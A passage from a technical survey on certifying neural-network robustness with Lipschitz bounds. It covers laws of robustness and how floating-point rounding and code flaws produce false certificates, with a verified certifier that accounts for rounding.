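Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the idea to networks of any depth. For a model with s weights, they proved a lower bound of order

√(nd/s)

up to logarithmic factors. A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about nd weights, d times as many as fitting alone.

A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant when the input dimension d is high. At a random point, the chance that it is far from its average is only about e^(−d/L²). To fit random labels, it must be far from its average at a sizeable share of the n training points, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A model with s weights of limited size and precision can represent roughly eˢ different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, s must be at least about nd/L², which gives the bound that L is at least about √(nd/s).

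Lipschitz functions of the inputs must concentrate around their average in this way, a property called isoperimetry, but the inputs need not be uniform on a sphere. The labels must also be noisy, since without noise a smooth, perfect classifier might exist, and the model must fit them more closely than the true rule does. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the conclusion could therefore be avoided by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

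They also speculate that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion weights, if the effective dimension of the images is about a hundred times smaller than their number of pixels. The largest LipNeXt model has 2 billion. The same reasoning gives 1 to 10 million weights for MNIST, while experiments by others had found robust networks with between 200,000 and 3 million. Those experiments measured accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, not Lipschitz constants, so the comparison is rough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions that Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to the usual classification losses.

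The counting argument fails if weights can be arbitrarily large, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. For two layers, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the original conjecture for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation, up to a logarithm:

L ≥ c √(n / (h log(Chnd)))

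for inputs on a sphere with d of at least 3. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane. After merging neurons that share a hyperplane, most points on a kink lie on no other kink. The jump in slope there equals that neuron's coefficient, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L. So even if the original weights are huge, the function has another description with limited weights, and counting works again. On a circle a kink is just a pair of points and the argument breaks down. For other Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture only for some small widths and ranges of dimension.

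*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) requires only that the inputs lie in the unit ball. For n points in d dimensions, one of its bounds grows as n^(1/d), because the points get closer together as n grows and fitting noisy labels on nearby points requires steep slopes. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.01, so this bound matters only in low dimensions or with extremely large data sets.

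### Small perturbations of random networks

A different kind of limit concerns networks before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a convolutional network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a single score. They assume that

- the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, scaled as in ordinary initialisation
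- the number of layers is fixed
- the activation has a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants
- the number of channels does not grow by more than a fixed factor from one layer to the next, and every layer has at least a multiple of log P channels, where P is the number of positions in the image.

For any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, they prove that one gradient step of bounded Euclidean length changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most of the input's N entries are not close to zero, the input's length is of order √N, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√N. For an input with 150,000 entries, 1/√N is about 0.3%. No result for random networks could do much better, because changing the sign of even a random linear classifier takes a perturbation of this order.

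The proof resembles the curvature argument that an adversarial example exists. With high probability, the score at x is at most a constant a and the gradient has norm at least a constant G. The gradient changes by at most G/3 within a distance of 2a/G, so moving that distance against the gradient at x lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. Daniely and Mehalel control the gradient by proving that the singular values of a random convolution stay below a constant, treating each frequency separately as in the Fourier method for computing a layer's norm.

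The condition on channels applies to the input too, so the theorem excludes large enough colour images, which have only three channels. The theorem also gives no value for the constant in front of ‖x‖/√N, and it covers only networks with random weights, whose classes have no meaning. Training can raise the score relative to the gradient, and margin losses do this.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at initialisation grows as √d for most standard architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, assuming that the average weight stays the same size. Standard initialisation makes the weights of a neuron with d inputs about 1/√d in size, so changes of size ε to all d inputs add up to about ε√d. The evidence for trained networks is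 experimental.

In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and finally disappeared as they penalised the gradient more strongly. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, so a network that is flat around its training data may not be flat elsewhere. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot have this problem, because its bound holds everywhere.

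### Elementwise activations and ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the choice of activation can limit certificates at any network size. Besides the 1/(2d) limit described earlier, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that networks of ordinary 1-Lipschitz layers cannot approximate the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). When d is large, this is barely better than returning 1/2 for every input, which has a worst-case error of 1/2.

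Depth does not help the network compute the maximum of its inputs. Suppose each of the d inputs is switched from 0 to 1 in turn, with all the others at 0, and the sizes of the resulting changes in a given neuron are added up. For an input entry the total is 1, because only its own switch affects it. In the next layer, the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1, so its total is also at most 1. An elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase this total. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the total for the output is at most 1 at any depth. At least one of the d switches therefore changes the output by no more than 1/d, while every switch changes the true maximum by 1.

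This argument covers every elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value. Keeping the slope's magnitude at 1 solves ReLU's problem in the Euclidean norm but is not enough in ℓ∞.

MaxMin networks overcome this limit only slowly as depth increases. The larger of two neurons can respond to the switches of both, so the total response can double with each activation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that a MaxMin network with M layers has an error of at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d, which is 0.34 for 784 inputs and nine layers. A MaxMin network needs a depth proportional to d to represent every function of d binary inputs, and deep MaxMin networks are hard to train.

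An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids the limit in one step. It computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a bias. If every entry of w is −c and b = −c for a large c, the output is the largest entry of x. Two layers of these neurons can represent any function of binary inputs. SortNet includes them as a special case. Its practical version sorts the inputs and multiplies each by a weight that is ρ times the previous one. During training, it avoids sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest that remains, which equals the weighted sum on average.

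SortNet certified 98.14% of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 93.40% at 0.3. Interval arithmetic certified 97.25% and 91.79% at the same radii on ordinary networks trained for it. On CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 56.94% of images at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255.

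## Rounding errors and false certificates

The bounds and certificates so far are theorems about real numbers. Computers mostly work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart.

Rounding errors can lead to a false certificate, meaning that an adversarial example exists within the certified radius. This can happen in two ways, which need separate fixes. The program that computes the bound may return a Lipschitz constant that is too small. Or the bound may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, while the rounded network that actually runs gives different scores.

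### Errors in computing the bound

Underestimating L inflates the certified radius. With a margin of 1 and a true L of 10, the radius is 0.071. Estimating L as 8 raises the certified radius to 0.088, and nothing rules out an adversarial example at a distance between the two radii.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so a bound computed from its estimate can be too small. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) warns that training may make this error worse, because training optimises the network "against" power iteration. Constraining the estimated norm does little to stop the weights from growing in directions that the iteration is slow to find.

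Even a correct formula can give a radius that is slightly too large after rounding. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, whose certified radii are mathematically exact. They moved the input towards the boundary by almost the computed radius and then tried many neighbouring floating-point numbers. This broke more than half of the certificates for random linear classifiers and up to 15% for a neural network trained on handwritten digits. The rates were lower, but not zero, when they also allowed for rounding in the length of the perturbation. Subtracting a small amount from every radius does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Some attacks still worked even after the radius was reduced by 0.1. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down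 and every upper limit up.

Ordinary programming mistakes can do much more damage than rounding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class for uncertified predictions.

The first flaw is in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling the vector. This makes no difference to a vector of ordinary length but matters for one of length 10⁻¹⁰. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6% too low.

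An attacker can exploit rounding errors without changing what the network computes. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes leave the scores and the true product of norms the same, but they made the code's estimate of the shrunken layer's norm far too small. The code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, the researchers found 8,682 that the code had certified but that had adversarial examples within that distance.

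The second flaw is that, when computing the extra class's score, the code leaves out every class tied for the top score instead of only the winning class. If all the scores are equal, no class remains, the extra class gets a score of minus infinity, and the code certifies the prediction for every ε. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who has the weights can find one by gradient descent.

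Only the third flaw comes from rounding itself. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything.

To rule out all three flaws, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks proofs about the code. Their program calculates with exact fractions and finds norms by Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the true norm from above. It cuts intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the error this causes. It computes square roots by an ancient method that repeatedly replaces a guess r for √a with the average of r and a/r. That average is never below √a, so stopping early still gives an upper bound. The proof assumes a few standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

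On a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at ε = 0.3, against 95.76% for GloRo's own code. But it was slow, taking 19 hours to compute the norms of a CIFAR-10 network. As Tobler and colleagues acknowledge, the proof also assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic, so it does not address the second fault.

### Errors in running the network

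Rounding can turn a function with a small Lipschitz constant into one with no Lipschitz constant. The function f(x) = x + 1, for example, has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives 1, but adding the next larger float32 number gives 1 + 2⁻²³. The inputs are 2⁻⁴⁷ apart and the outputs 2⁻²³ apart, so rounding has stretched the distance by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If the inputs had more digits and the output were rounded the same way, this factor could be made arbitrarily large.

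Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that complete verifiers, which aim to decide exactly whether an adversarial example exists, make false claims when they ignore rounding errors. These verifiers leave no slack, whereas a Lipschitz certificate usually has plenty because L overestimates how fast the margin can fall. That slack might be enough to absorb the rounding errors.

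*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that a certificate can be false for a network run in float32. The experiments used the verified certifier and the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested it on. Starting from a test image, the search crossed the decision boundary and then worked back along the same line, looking for an input whose certificate covered a point that the float32 network put in another class. It stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network, with radii of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. That close to the boundary, the margin and Lε are both nearly zero, but the rounding errors are as large as anywhere else.

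The radii depend on the number format. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, they ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. In float64, which keeps 53, they were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Murray also searched around the certified test images at the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3, considering only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no false certificates for these three networks. It could have missed some, but most images pass the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

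### How large biases create false certificates

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network, then chose biases in the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the scores barely change, and the small difference arises because the large bias keeps every neuron in that layer switched on. The formal proof by Tobler and colleagues covers only networks without biases, but the same check applies here because the product bound does not depend on biases.

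In float32 the cancellation is incomplete. If a signal of 0.3 is added to one million, the nearest float32 number is 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting one million leaves 0.3125. The subtraction is exact, but the rounding error from the addition remains. That error is about one part in 100 million of the sum but 4% of the signal. In general, rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being rounded, so when two large numbers nearly cancel, the error can be large compared with what remains.

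The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier issued 9,549 certificates at ε = 0.3, and Murray's search proved 24 of them false. The two other networks, with larger biases, lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and had more false certificates.

| Data | ε | Bias | False certificates found | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
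| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits, because the search may have missed adversarial examples.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used cancellation to hide two backdoors. In the first, a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, and the network flips its answers when the result is 0. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in float64 and 0.11% in float32. In the second, a neuron adds 512 ones, a huge number and the negative of that number. The sum is 512 if the ones come first, but 0 if the huge number comes first, because rounding removes each 1 added to it. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and how many images the network processes at once. Szász and colleagues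 tested eight verifiers, none based on global Lipschitz constants, and all missed both backdoors.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

Since the rounded network has no usable Lipschitz constant, Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the winning score and a rival's, and let m be the margin over that rival as computed in floating point. Getting from the computed margin at x to the computed margin at x + δ takes three steps:

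- from the computed to the exact margin at x, a change of at most E₁
- from the exact margin at x to the exact margin at x + δ, a change of at most Lε
- from the exact to the computed margin at x + δ, a change of at most E₂

The certificate is valid if, for every rival,

m > Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₂ has to cover every input in the ball of radius ε, so measuring the error at a few points is not enough. Murray derives both errors layer by layer. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weights W and bias b, let D be a bound on the rounding error so far and r a bound on the length of the layer's exact input. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero, the error after the layer is at most

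(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) D + κ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in float32, and |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The first term is the error from earlier layers, scaled by this layer, and the rest is the error this layer adds. The matrix |W| appears because products of opposite sign can cancel while their rounding errors add up. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), ‖W‖ is √2 but ‖|W|‖ is 2.

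Murray's formula for κ simplifies to

κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

which has the same form as the binomial bound, with u in place of ε. Each of up to n + 1 roundings can multiply a product by at most 1 + u. With 784 inputs, κ is about 0.00005 in float32 but 0.47 in float16.

Because the bound grows with r, it detects the large biases. A bias of one million on each of 128 neurons gives the last layer an input of length about 11 million, which makes E₁ and E₂ too large for any certificate at the usual ε. Murray's certifier rejected all 598 false certificates in the table and every counterexample from the search at tiny radii. It also checks that no number can exceed the largest one the format can hold, because the error formulas fail above that limit.

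Before deployment, there is time to tighten the error bounds by also running the network in float64. The worst-case error at x can then be replaced with the difference between the two runs at x plus a tiny bound on the float64 error. The float64 run also gives the actual length of each layer's output at x. Adding the most that a perturbation of size ε can change this length gives a smaller r for the whole ball.

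All these formulas need upper bounds on spectral norms. Murray computes them by Gram iteration in float64, bounds the rounding error of each matrix product, and adds that bound to the result before taking the square root. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds, and the bounds for each layer agreed to about ten digits with those computed using exact fractions. Using simple bounds such as the Frobenius norm instead of Gram iteration would have made the product of the layer bounds for a whole network 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large.

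### Certified accuracy, speed and ERAN

The next table gives certified robust accuracy for networks that run in float32. EMNIST contains handwritten characters and has versions with 62 and 47 classes. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements. ERAN is a verifier that tracks upper and lower limits for every neuron. Murray knows of no other public tool that accounts for floating-point execution and works on networks of this size.

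| Data | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, worst-case errors | Murray, with float64 run | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
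| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | not tested | not tested |

Worst-case rounding errors remove little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where they remove more than half. Murray points to the size of the input relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the input's norm, which is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST. CIFAR-10 images also have about four times as many entries as EMNIST images, which makes κ larger in the first layer. The hidden layers don't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has identical ones and loses less than one point.

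ERAN loses more because it adds a rounding error to every product in its analysis, and these errors build up through the layers. The float32 column favors ERAN. Its own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray modified the float64 mode to include only part of the float32 rounding. ERAN also had an easier task, because it works in ℓ∞ and Murray gave it a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. However, all these networks suit Murray's method because GloRo training had given them a small product of norms.

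Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, not counting the time to compute the norms, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Neither tool lost any certificates in float64 when it accounted for rounding, but neither certified any inputs in float16.

Another approach is to translate the network into C code and check it with general tools for verifying programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested such tools on 912 problems. With no extra models of the mathematical functions, CBMC solved the most, 371, but gave wrong answers on another 121. ESBMC made no mistakes in that setting but solved only 162.

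### What the proof covers

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The checked results include the error formulas, the certificate and the float64 version of Gram iteration. They rely on standard properties of the spectral norm, which Murray assumed without proof. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, though its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' program.

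The pen-and-paper proof of the error bound covers every order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. Murray's extension to software that replaces extremely small results with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32, also has only a pen-and-paper proof. The theory does not yet cover hardware that fuses several operations or mixes number formats.

The theorem requires an activation that acts on each entry separately, maps zero to zero, has a Lipschitz constant and involves no rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh, which clips its input to between −1 and 1, qualify. Tanh, the sigmoid, sine and cosine do not, because computers can only approximate them. MaxMin involves no rounding but compares two neurons, so the theorem as stated excludes it. Murray expects that convolutions with zero padding already fit the theory, and that skip connections and activations with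 rounding would each need one more error term.
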